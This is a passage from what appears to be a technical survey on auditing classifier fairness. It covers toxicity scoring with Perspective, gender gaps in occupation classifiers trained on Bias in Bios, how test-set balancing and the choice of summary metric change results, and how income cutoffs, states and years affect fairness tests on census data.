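| Religion | 94.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Race | 87.7% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Sexuality | 84.4% | 73.0% | 78.3% |

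The classifier had a slightly higher F1 on gender than on race but a lower recall, so it missed a larger share of the hate based on gender. It scored lowest on sexuality by every measure. Yet *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma and Qwen models, and each had its highest AUC on either LGBTQ+ or Christian targets and its lowest on either women or Black people. The two studies used different models and texts, and F1, unlike AUC, depends on the classification threshold and on how much of the text is hateful.

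*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reran an earlier benchmark and found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so only 15% of these flags were right. Many of the harmless texts contained the word "gay", including one in which the speaker was glad to be gay. Perspective was still making this error seven years after Borkan and colleagues tested the remedy for it.

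Repeated audits of commercial models can be expensive because the auditor needs a score for every test comment. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of scores needed by training two stand-in models that fit the scores collected so far, one with the largest possible AUC gap between groups and one with the smallest. The auditor then requests scores for the comments on which the two models disagree most. On Civil Comments, this method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The researchers deliberately gave the audited classifier a large gap of about 0.14, so the result supports the method but doesn't show how fair any commercial model is.

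### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in December 2026, but it will remain active only until the 31st, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw cites new AI capabilities and lower demand for a separate toxicity service as reasons for the closure.

Even before the closure, auditors could not be sure they were testing the same classifier twice, because Jigsaw retrained it without giving users a way to keep an old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a popular set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark, although the models had not changed.

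The likely replacements have similar problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's labeled data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version. Llama Guard lets users write their own definition of harmful content in the prompt. To preserve a fixed point of comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Auditors will still be able to compute new metrics from those scores, but they will not be able to score new text with Perspective.

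## Occupation classifiers tested on balanced and unbalanced biographies

An occupation classifier chooses among many jobs, whereas COMPAS and toxicity classifiers make a yes-or-no prediction. An audit of an occupation classifier therefore produces a separate gap between women and men for every occupation, and the auditor has to decide how to combine these gaps into an overall result. The auditor also has to decide whether the test set should contain as many male nurses as female ones. Either choice can reverse the result for the same model.

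### Gender gaps in Bias in Bios

Most of these audits use data from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The researchers searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 28 occupations, ranging from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). A classifier predicts the occupation from everything after that first sentence. Gender is inferred from the pronouns in the text, so everyone is labelled as either a woman or a man. The researchers had online recruiting in mind, where software may need to identify people's occupations from their web pages.

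The study trained three kinds of classifier, from simple word counts to a neural network, and measured the gap in true positive rates between women and men for each occupation. For surgeons, this gap is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier recognizes as surgeons minus the share of male surgeons it recognizes. The classifiers tended to recognize the minority gender in an occupation less often than the majority gender. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86.

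Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" reduced the gaps, but a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 remained. A classifier could still guess a person's gender from the remaining words up to 68% of the time, even with the same number of women and men in each occupation.

These gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, and the word-count classifier recognized 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. The share of women among the surgeons it found was therefore:

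(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter who relied on this classifier would start with a pool that was 14.6% women and end up with one that was 11.6% women. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds, with the people found in each round becoming the candidates for the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking.

### One model on three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, tested how much such results depend on the gender balance of the test set. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict occupations from the biographies, then scored it on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They balanced one version by removing biographies of the majority gender in each occupation (subsampling) and the other by repeating biographies of the minority gender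 (oversampling).

They used nine metrics. Six summarize the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. For each of these rates, one metric is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data, and the other is the sum of the absolute gaps over all occupations. The last three metrics add up distances between probability distributions:

- Independence compares the predictions for each gender with the predictions for everyone. It corresponds to demographic parity.
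- Separation makes the same comparison among people with the same true occupation, and corresponds to equalized odds.
- Sufficiency compares the true occupations of people with the same predicted occupation, and is related to calibration.

| Metric | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate, sum of gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
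| False positive rate, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate, sum of gaps | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision, sum of gaps | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The finding about true positive rates holds on all three test sets. A summed gap of 2.35 over 28 occupations is an average of about 8 percentage points per occupation. But an auditor measuring precision would conclude from the original data that the model's predictions are more reliable for an occupation's majority gender, and from balanced data that they are less reliable. Sufficiency improves or gets much worse depending on how the auditor balances the set.

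### Why the precision gap changes sign

About 91% of the nurses in this data are women. Consider a hypothetical test set with 900 female and 100 male nurses, plus 10,000 women and 10,000 men in other jobs. The model recognizes 90% of the female nurses and 70% of the male ones. It has learned that nurses are usually women, so it wrongly labels 1% of the other women as nurses but only 0.2% of the other men. The table lists results for women first and men second, assuming that balancing doesn't change the people in other jobs.

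| | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 900 / 100 | 900 / 900 | 100 / 100 |
| Nurses the model recognizes | 810 / 70 | 810 / 630 | 90 / 70 |
| Others it labels as nurses | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 90% / 70% |
| Precision | 89% / 78% | 89% / 97% | 47% / 78% |
| Precision gap (points) | +11 | −8 | −30 |

In the original set, female nurses are so common that they outnumber the women whom the model mislabels as nurses. Once women and men are equally likely to be nurses, the two groups differ only in the model's error rates, and the model mislabels women as nurses five times as often as men. Precision on a balanced set therefore depends on error rates that the auditor has already measured, so it is not independent evidence of bias.

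True positive rates stay the same after balancing because each one covers a single gender within a single occupation. False positive rates are less stable than in a yes-or-no task because the people who are not nurses belong to 27 other occupations, and balancing changes the mix. For example, if a model often mistakes dietitians for nurses, its false positive rate for women will fall when subsampling removes most of the female dietitians. The effect was small in this experiment.

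Two papers can use the same name for a metric but measure different things. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, had already tested a RoBERTa classifier on a subsampled test set. Seven of their nine results are close to the later ones, but they reported a precision correlation of +0.40, compared with −0.89 in the later paper. Their precision gaps added up to 0.015, or an average of 0.05 percentage points per occupation. That is implausibly small for a model whose true positive rates differed by 8.5 points on average, so the two papers probably calculated precision differently.

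### Why the distance measures move

Independence falls because balancing gives women and men the same mix of jobs, just as resampling equalized selection rates in the earlier two-group example.

The fall in separation is more surprising, because separation compares people in the same occupation and the gaps in true positive rates did not shrink. The fall is partly explained by the fact that the metric compares each gender with everyone in the occupation. In the nurse example, the model recognizes 88% of all nurses in the original set, close to the women's 90% and far from the men's 70%. In a balanced set it recognizes 80%, halfway between the two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual distance for this purpose, gives more weight to one large difference than to two moderate ones. If we count only whether the model predicts "nurse", balancing the set reduces the total distance from 0.117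 to 0.065, even though the model's rates for women and men stay the same. This is a drop of 44%, but Orgad and Belinkov measured a drop of 85% to 90%, which they do not explain.

Sufficiency differs between the two balanced sets partly because they contain different numbers of people in each job. In the example, the set has 1,800 nurses after oversampling and 200 after subsampling. When nurses are rare, a larger share of the people the model labels as nurses are labeled wrongly, and the difference between women and men grows. This explains why the subsampled result is worse, though probably not why it is 12 times as high.

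### Whether a test set should be balanced

Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets. They argue that a metric's value depends on the makeup of the whole dataset, so a dataset for measuring bias should be as unbiased as possible. As in the two-group example, a balanced set suits a developer comparing two models, but not an employer who wants to know how a model will behave in practice.

In the nurse example, a recruiter who contacts everyone the model labels a nurse will be right about 89% of the women and 78% of the men. On the subsampled set, the model would appear to be wrong about most of the women. Women's share of the surgeons would also appear to fall from 50% to 43%, when it actually falls from 14.6% to 11.6%.

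But the original test set may not match the recruiter's candidates either. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people with online biographies differ from the overall workforce, but they think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That assumption is reasonable for gaps in true positive rates, but it would not be for gaps in precision. If 800 of the 1,000 nurses in the example were women instead of 900, the precision gap would disappear, with both groups at 88%.

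An auditor can avoid choosing between a balanced and an unbalanced test set by measuring error rates for each gender and occupation, then using those rates to calculate precision for the people the model will assess. The calculation is reliable only if those people's biographies resemble the ones in the test set.

Balancing also doesn't make estimates for small groups more precise. A quarter of the 1,406 rappers is about 350 people, of whom about 34 are women. With a true positive rate of 70%, the 95% interval for those women is about 15 points either way. Subsampling would discard about 280 of the men and leave the interval for women unchanged. Oversampling would repeat each woman's biography about nine times, and an auditor who mistook the copies for new people would report an interval of about 5 points either way.

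### Combining gaps across occupations

With 28 gaps, an auditor can report the sum, the average, the largest gap or the root mean square (RMS), which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe most of these as versions of one formula, the generalized mean of n gaps v₁ to vₙ:

M = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average and setting it to 2 gives the RMS. As p grows, the result approaches the largest gap. A higher p therefore gives more weight to the worst occupations. Two invented models with four occupations each illustrate this:

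| | Gaps (points) | Sum | Average | RMS | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 0, 16 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Model B looks fairer by the sum and the average, and less fair by the other two. If a company is hiring only for the fourth occupation, the average is misleading.

All these summaries ignore the direction of each gap. If an auditor keeps the plus and minus signs, a 20-point gap in favor of women among nurses cancels a 20-point gap in favor of men among surgeons. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. The overall difference in true positive rates between men and women was 6.05 points, but the RMS over occupations was 28.50. A bias-reduction method called DDP lowered the overall difference to 5.72 and raised the RMS to 30.41, so the choice of summary determines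 whether DDP made the model slightly fairer or slightly less fair.

The correlation that De-Arteaga and colleagues reported has a different weakness. It shows whether a model's errors follow the existing imbalance between women and men, but not how large those errors are. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the correlation would stay the same.

Even after researchers agree on a summary, they have to weigh fairness against accuracy. Han and colleagues compared four methods for reducing bias on the biographies, with four groups defined by gender and wealth and the RMS over occupations as the summary. Each method has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so researchers must choose which version to compare. Han and colleagues tried seven rules for choosing, such as taking the fairest version or the most accurate one. Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule.

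### Combining gaps across groups

With more than two groups, the auditor also has to decide what to compare each group with. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 metrics that met their criteria. They showed that 22 of these follow one of three general forms:

- Pairwise comparison takes the gap between every two groups.
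- Background comparison takes the gap between each group and a reference, such as everyone in the test set or a privileged group.
- Multi-group comparison puts all the groups into one calculation, such as the highest rate minus the lowest.

Metrics of the same form can still differ in which rate they compare and whether they use differences or ratios. Exceptions include two toxicity metrics, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC, which use a different kind of comment on each side of the comparison.

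The form affects the result, and so does the number of groups. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% for one group and 90% for every other group, and all groups are the same size.

| | Four groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between pairs | 15 points | 6 points |
| Average gap from the overall rate | 11 points | 5 points |
| Highest rate minus lowest | 30 points | 30 points |
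| Sum of gaps between pairs | 90 points | 270 points |

With a 10-point tolerance, the model fails by both averages with four groups and passes by both with ten, although it treats the worst-off group the same way. Summing the gaps has the opposite problem, because the total grows as the auditor adds groups. Czarnowska and colleagues found that three published metrics had this flaw or a similar one, including two that many other papers relied on. They recommend correcting for the number of groups and reporting each group's result.

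The metrics were also tested on sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative. For sentences that mention cisgender people, a metric based on false negatives showed a prominent bias and one based on false positives showed none, because the classifier mislabeled positive sentences about this group but not negative ones.

Researchers disagree about how many fairness metrics to report. Orgad and Belinkov recommend measuring many unless there is a good reason to choose a particular one. Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting them all, and suggest choosing metrics based on the question and the harm at stake. Choosing this way is better for a deployed model, since a long list of metrics can repeat the same evidence or let a company pick the most flattering figure. Reporting many is more useful when researchers propose a new way to reduce bias and don't know what it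 might make worse.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its decisions

Intrinsic metrics measure bias in a model's internal representations, the numbers into which it converts words. They might test whether "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". Extrinsic metrics measure bias in how a model performs a task, such as predicting occupations. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias, and about a third used only intrinsic metrics, so they did not measure bias in the models' decisions.

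Measuring how easily gender can be recovered from a model's representations is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. Orgad and colleagues took this measurement on RoBERTa, using a second classifier. Training the model on data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation cut the correlation for true positive rates from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained about as easy to recover. When they retrained only the model's final layer on the original data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. The model still had the information about gender, and the balanced training had mostly changed how it used that information.

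The intrinsic measure was a useful warning that the bias could return, but it did not predict current decisions well. Across differently trained models, it explained at most 35% of the variation in any extrinsic metric. After the retraining, it explained 57% of the variation in sufficiency, the highest figure for any metric. When Orgad and Belinkov took the intrinsic measurement on WinoBias, a set of sentences about stereotyped jobs, instead of on the biographies, the figure for sufficiency fell to 2.5%.

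*The Birth of Bias* (2022) provides some evidence that bias in a model's internal representations affects bias in its decisions. In an older type of language model, changing the bias in the representations of input words changed the bias in a later task. But internal bias can affect a model's decisions without being a reliable measure of how biased those decisions are.

### Newer language models

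An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, avoided the problem of who is in the test set by changing only the names. They took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men from each occupation and inserted each of 470 first names into all of them. They asked four language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters to predict the occupation. The models were right more often when the name's gender matched the occupation's majority gender. In one case, Llama 3.1 predicted "pastor" for a biography with the name Luis and "journalist" for the same biography with the name Alejandra.

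Every name appears in the same biographies, so differences in experience or writing style cannot explain the gap. For the same reason, the test cannot detect bias that comes from how women and men describe their work. The researchers also measured how feminine each name was in the models' representations. This intrinsic measure correlated moderately with the bias in predictions (rank correlations of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral), but it missed some biased occupations, including nurses.

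Other recent studies have used the biographies with different metrics, so their results are hard to compare with the original ones. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) measure how much predicted occupations differ between groups when there are more than two possible labels. Under this measure, as under independence, a perfect classifier would be unfair whenever women and men have different jobs. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues compare a language model's AUC for women and men when it separates professors from everyone else. The original study found the largest gaps in occupations with few women or few men. Women are 45% of the professors in the data, so this test could easily miss that pattern.

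*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the RMS of the gaps in true positive rates, but gives a small Qwen model only two options for each biography, the correct occupation and a fixed alternative. The size of the gap then depends on the alternative. A model that associates surgery with men may mistake a female surgeon for a nurse but is much less likely to mistake her for a DJ.

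## Census income data: the income cutoff, the state and the year

In census income data, the researcher creates the label by choosing an income cutoff and counting everyone who earns more as positive, whereas people in a biography dataset state their own occupations. The best-known census income dataset uses a cutoff of $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) showed how much the results of fairness tests depend on this cutoff, and built new census datasets that let auditors compare states and years.

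### The Adult dataset and its cutoff

UCI Adult contains records for 48,842 people who answered a US government survey in March 1994. Each row gives 14 facts about a person, including age, education, occupation, sex and race, and a label for whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of Adult in the research they reviewed.

Adult records only whether each person's income is above the cutoff, so researchers could not try another one. The documentation named its source only as the "1994 Census database". Ding and colleagues traced it to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month, and rebuilt the file from the original records. They accepted a survey variable only if every row in Adult had an exact match on that variable and on all the variables they had already matched. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns, and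 country of birth came very close. The rebuilt file has 49,531 people and includes their actual incomes.

In 1994, the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicted that nobody earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right about 76% of the time overall, 88% for Black people and 89% for women. Ding and colleagues compared these groups using logistic regression.

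| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Improvement (points) | 9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Share of the "no" model's errors removed | 38% | 28% | 34% |

The logistic regression is most accurate for Black people and women, mostly because few people in either group earned more than $50,000. Predicting $50,000 or less for everyone in these groups would usually be right. An auditor who compared only accuracy would miss that the model improves on this constant prediction by less for these two groups than for everyone together. The last two rows are approximate, because the percentiles describe the US population and the accuracies describe the people in the file.

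The model that always predicts "no" is useless, but it is 76% accurate and passes several fairness tests. It satisfies demographic parity perfectly because it selects nobody from any group, and it satisfies equalized odds because every group has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. Predictive parity is undefined because there are no positive predictions to check.

A model that makes positive predictions can fail equal opportunity. Ding and colleagues trained a gradient boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, on the rebuilt data. It identified 58.0% of the white people who earned more than $50,000 and 46.5% of the Black people who did.

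The share of people above the cutoff also depends on who is in the dataset. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists one positive label for every 3.03 negative ones in Adult. In Census-Income (KDD), a larger dataset, it lists one for every 15.30, partly because that dataset includes children and people without jobs. A model that always predicted the negative label would be 94% accurate on Census-Income (KDD).

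With so few positive labels, chance can also determine whether an audit finds a disparity. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, drew 100 random samples from Adult, trained a simple linear classifier on each, and tested for a difference in true positive rates on 6,000 people per sample. The lowest group's rate was on average 0.83 of the highest group's for sex and 0.74 for race. The gap was larger for race, but it was statistically significant in only 54% of the samples, compared with 76% for sex. It was harder to detect because each test set had only about 600 Black people, of whom roughly 70 would have earned more than $50,000.

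### Moving the cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000

Ding and colleagues used the actual incomes to relabel the file at cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cutoff, they trained a gradient boosted model on 32,094 people and tested it on another 13,755. The models' accuracy and their violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity varied substantially with the cutoff. They concluded that in many cases the $50,000 cutoff understates the problem.

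They also tested three methods for reducing bias. Learning fair representations (LFR) re-encodes the data before training so that it reveals less about group membership. Exponentiated gradient (ExpGrad) adds a fairness constraint during training. Post-processing leaves the model alone and gives each group its own decision threshold. When the researchers used these methods to enforce demographic parity, they found three effects:

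- Achieving parity cost much more accuracy at cutoffs near $25,000 than at cutoffs near $50,000.
- With ExpGrad, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cutoff rose.
- At high cutoffs, the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became so wide that it was difficult to compare the methods.

An invented example shows why the first two effects are likely. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped income distributions (on a log scale) with the same spread, and group A's average is half a standard deviation higher. A model ranks everyone perfectly by income but has to select the same share of each group, so the share it selects from each is the average of the two base rates.

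| | Cutoff near the middle | Higher cutoff | Very high cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, A / B | 60% / 40% | 23% / 11% | 6% / 2% |
| Difference in base rates (points) | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Ratio of base rates, B to A | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy lost to achieve parity (points) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| TPR after achieving parity, A / B | 84% / 100% | 74% / 100% | 67% / 100% |

The loss in accuracy depends on the difference between the base rates, which is largest near the middle of the income distribution, while the gap in true positive rates depends on the ratio of the base rates, which falls as the cutoff rises. At the highest cutoff, a perfect model without any correction would pass a demographic parity test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, but the ratio of its selection rates would be 0.33.

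The intervals widen as the cutoff rises because fewer people have positive labels. About 10% of the people in Adult are Black, so the test set had around 1,375 Black people, of whom about 165 earned more than $50,000. At a true positive rate of 46.5%, the 95% interval is about 8 points either way. If only 3% of Black people exceeded the cutoff, the rate would be estimated from about 41 people and the interval would be 15 points either way. A gap between groups would then have to be very large to be distinguishable from noise.

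Ding and colleagues obtained similar results when they enforced equal opportunity with ExpGrad and post-processing. They chose LFR's settings at the $50,000 cutoff and kept them at every other cutoff, so LFR's results at those cutoffs may reflect poor tuning as well as the change of label.

Later researchers have often moved the cutoff to the median. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which examines how anonymizing data affects fairness, uses the median by default and then varies it. But the median varies by state. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) reports that median income in 2015 survey data was $45,000 in Connecticut, $36,000 in California and $31,100 in Utah. A $50,000 cutoff is therefore close to the median in Connecticut but far above it in Utah. If an organization uses a real income limit, an auditor should test at that limit. Otherwise, it makes more sense to report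 results over a range of cutoffs.

### Five new prediction tasks

To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues used the American Community Survey (ACS), a mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million US households a year. Their software package, folktables, creates five prediction tasks from the survey's public records. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The table gives accuracy on the national data for 2018. The first accuracy column is for a model that always predicts the more common answer.

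| Prediction | People included | Constant answer | Logistic regression | Gradient boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | Young adults, 18 to 35 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Employed | Ages 16 to 90 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
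| Commute over 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

When predicting whether people stayed at the same address, logistic regression is only 0.1 points more accurate than a constant answer. If it gives nearly everyone the same prediction, it will show almost no gap between groups, for the same reason that the constant "no" passes on Adult. An auditor should therefore report the accuracy of a constant answer next to any fairness result. Other researchers have used the health insurance task to test many data preparation choices at once.

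Ding and colleagues intend these tasks for comparing methods, not for measuring discrimination in jobs, health care or housing. They warn against using these datasets as the only basis for substantive research on inequality. The data cover only the United States, and some groups are so small in some states that conclusions about them may be highly inaccurate. They also write that testing a method on such data may give the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

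Another limit is that no decision follows from these predictions. Nobody gains or loses anything when a model guesses that they earn more than $50,000, so an auditor can measure a gap in selection rates but cannot tell which group the gap would harm. Fabris and colleagues also list contrived prediction tasks among their reasons for doubting that Adult and the other most popular datasets are suitable as general tests of fairness. People do report their own income, though, whereas an arrest may reflect how closely police watch a group.

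### How gaps differ between states

When Ding and colleagues trained and tested a separate income model in each state, the effect of the bias-reduction methods varied widely. LFR reduced the violation of demographic parity by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others, including Hawaii. Post-processing lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. In Maine, none of the three methods noticeably changed either accuracy or the violation of equal opportunity.

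The populations behind these results are very different. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) describes the 2019 income data for every state. The numbers of Black people and the shares earning more than $50,000 given below are derived from its figures.

| | People in the data | Black people | Earned over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 40,639 | about 2,200 | 50% |
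| California | 197,193 | about 8,500 | 44% |
| Texas | 138,293 | about 12,300 | 39% |
| Maine | 7,104 | about 74 | 32% |
| Montana | 5,547 | 20 | 32% |
| Mississippi | 13,159 | about 3,900 | 28% |
| Puerto Rico | 9,270 | about 1,200 | 12% |

A model that always predicted that a person earns no more than $50,000 would be right half the time in Massachusetts and 88% of the time in Puerto Rico, so the same cutoff creates a different prediction task in each place.

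Small groups are an even bigger problem. Ding and colleagues kept 20% of each state's data for testing. In Maine, that would be about 15 Black people, of whom perhaps five earned more than $50,000. A true positive rate based on five people can move only in steps of 20 percentage points, so an equal opportunity result for Black people in Maine provides very little information. Some of the variation between states must be noise from small samples, but such noise is a less likely explanation for differences between large states such as California and Texas.

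The auditor also has to decide whether to train one national model or one for each state. Ding and colleagues compared both options on the income task, measuring the gap as the share of white people the model selects minus the share of Black people, in percentage points.

| | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
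| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

State models were more accurate in every row. At the national level, LFR lowered accuracy by 3 points and reduced the gap by only about 1 point, while post-processing lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and removed nearly all of the gap.

Equal selection rates for two groups in every state don't guarantee equal rates nationally. Suppose a model selects 50% of both groups in one state and 30% of both groups in another. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the first state, the model selects 46% of group A and 34% of group B overall. This effect was small in the real data, where the state models with post-processing had a national gap of only 0.6 points. But a company that operates in only a few states could see a much larger gap.

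Because states differ so much, a researcher can influence a result by choosing where to test. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses Alabama because it is one of the states with the largest fairness violations in *Retiring Adult*. This makes the test demanding, but its results may not be typical. The state experiments in *Retiring Adult* measured gaps by race, while the Alabama income test compares men and women. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids relying on one case by running 120 tests, which combine the five tasks, eight states and three protected attributes (gender, age and race).

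### Training in one state and testing in another

A developer may have data from only one state and want to use a model trained on it elsewhere. Ding and colleagues trained income models in one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and demographic parity could change in either direction. A model they had adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the training state could violate it in another.

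Ghodsi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simple linear classifier and measured gaps in error rates between racial groups. When they trained it in California and tested it on other states, the median gap between Black and white people was 8.1 points in false positive rates and 12.8 points in false negative rates. For the "Other" group, which combines everyone who is neither Black nor white, the median gap in false negative rates was among the lowest of all the states for the models trained in California (9.6 points), Delaware (8.9) and Hawaii (1.1).

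Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that these three models do well because many people in their training data belong to the "Other" group. That explanation fits Hawaii, where the group is 71% of the data, and California, where it is 34%, but not Delaware, where it is only 8%.

Puerto Rico's model also had small gaps in false negative rates, but only because it missed almost all the high earners in every group. In its training data, 88% of people earned $50,000 or less, so it behaved much like the model that always predicts "no". An auditor who looked only at these gaps would have ranked it among the fairest models.

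Ghodsi and colleagues found that a model trained on the whole country had smaller gaps than most of the state models when those were used in other states. Ding and colleagues found that state models do better, but they tested each one in its own state. Together, the results favor local data when it is available and national data otherwise.

To reduce bias before applying a model elsewhere, Ghodsi and colleagues reweighted the training data and penalized the model for depending on race. This shrank the gaps on average, but the corrected national model still had large gaps between Black and white people in states such as Missouri, Montana and Arkansas. The Montana result is based on 20 Black people.

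They also tried to predict where a model would be unfair by measuring how similar the states' data were. They report that models were generally fairer in states that resembled the country as a whole, but their own summary includes exceptions. North Carolina was the most similar to the other states and Massachusetts the least. Yet the gaps in false positive and false negative rates add up to 0.35 for North Carolina, 0.30 for Massachusetts, and 0.17 for Idaho, which was in the middle for similarity. Similarity is at best a rough guide, and an auditor still needs test data from the place where an organization will use the model.

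Two studies from 2026 repeat this kind of test with models trained in California. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, tested income models in 11 other states. They looked at how the overall selection rate changes when the racial makeup of the population does:

overall selection rate = r₀ + π × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₀ and r₁ are the selection rates of two groups, and π is the second group's share of the population. If a model selects 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as π rises from 0 to 1, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points. A change in racial makeup alone therefore cannot change a demographic parity gap. If the gap differs between states, people in the same racial group must also differ between those states, for example in their jobs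 or education.

Taturyan and colleagues found that models corrected with standard methods selected fewer people in states with a larger share of white residents, which they call a geographic bias. By the formula, however, racial makeup should hardly affect a state's selection rate if a correction has made the two groups' rates nearly equal. A more likely explanation is that many of the whitest states, such as Maine, have a smaller share of high earners than California. The researchers' own method keeps the overall selection rate closer to a fixed target in every state, which is only desirable if the same share of people should receive a positive prediction everywhere. The results do support the 2021 finding that satisfying a fairness constraint in one state does not keep a model's behavior the same in others.

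Dentcheva and Tian found a milder pattern when they predicted public health insurance and compared women with men. They trained a plain linear classifier on Californian data and divided the lower true positive rate by the higher one in each of eight states. The average ratio ranged only from 0.93 in Florida to 0.96 in Massachusetts, and was 0.94 in California. The ratio varied more between repeated samples from a single state than the averages varied between states. Chance also pulls the average down, because the ratio can never exceed 1.

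The model's fairness was fairly steady across states, but its F1 ranged from 0.63 in California to 0.69 in Illinois. The income results might suggest the reverse. Moving a model to another state does not always make it less fair, because the effect depends on the task, the groups and the metric.

### Why gaps were steadier over time

Ding and colleagues also trained income models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the violation of demographic parity stayed almost constant, with or without a correction for bias. The violation of equal opportunity was similarly stable. They left open why the year mattered so much less than the state.

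Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) provide a likely explanation in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They found that the income data differed between states mainly in the inputs, such as race, hours worked and type of employer, while the main change within a state between 2014 and 2018 was in the label. Prices and wages rise over time, so more people earn over $50,000 for the same work.

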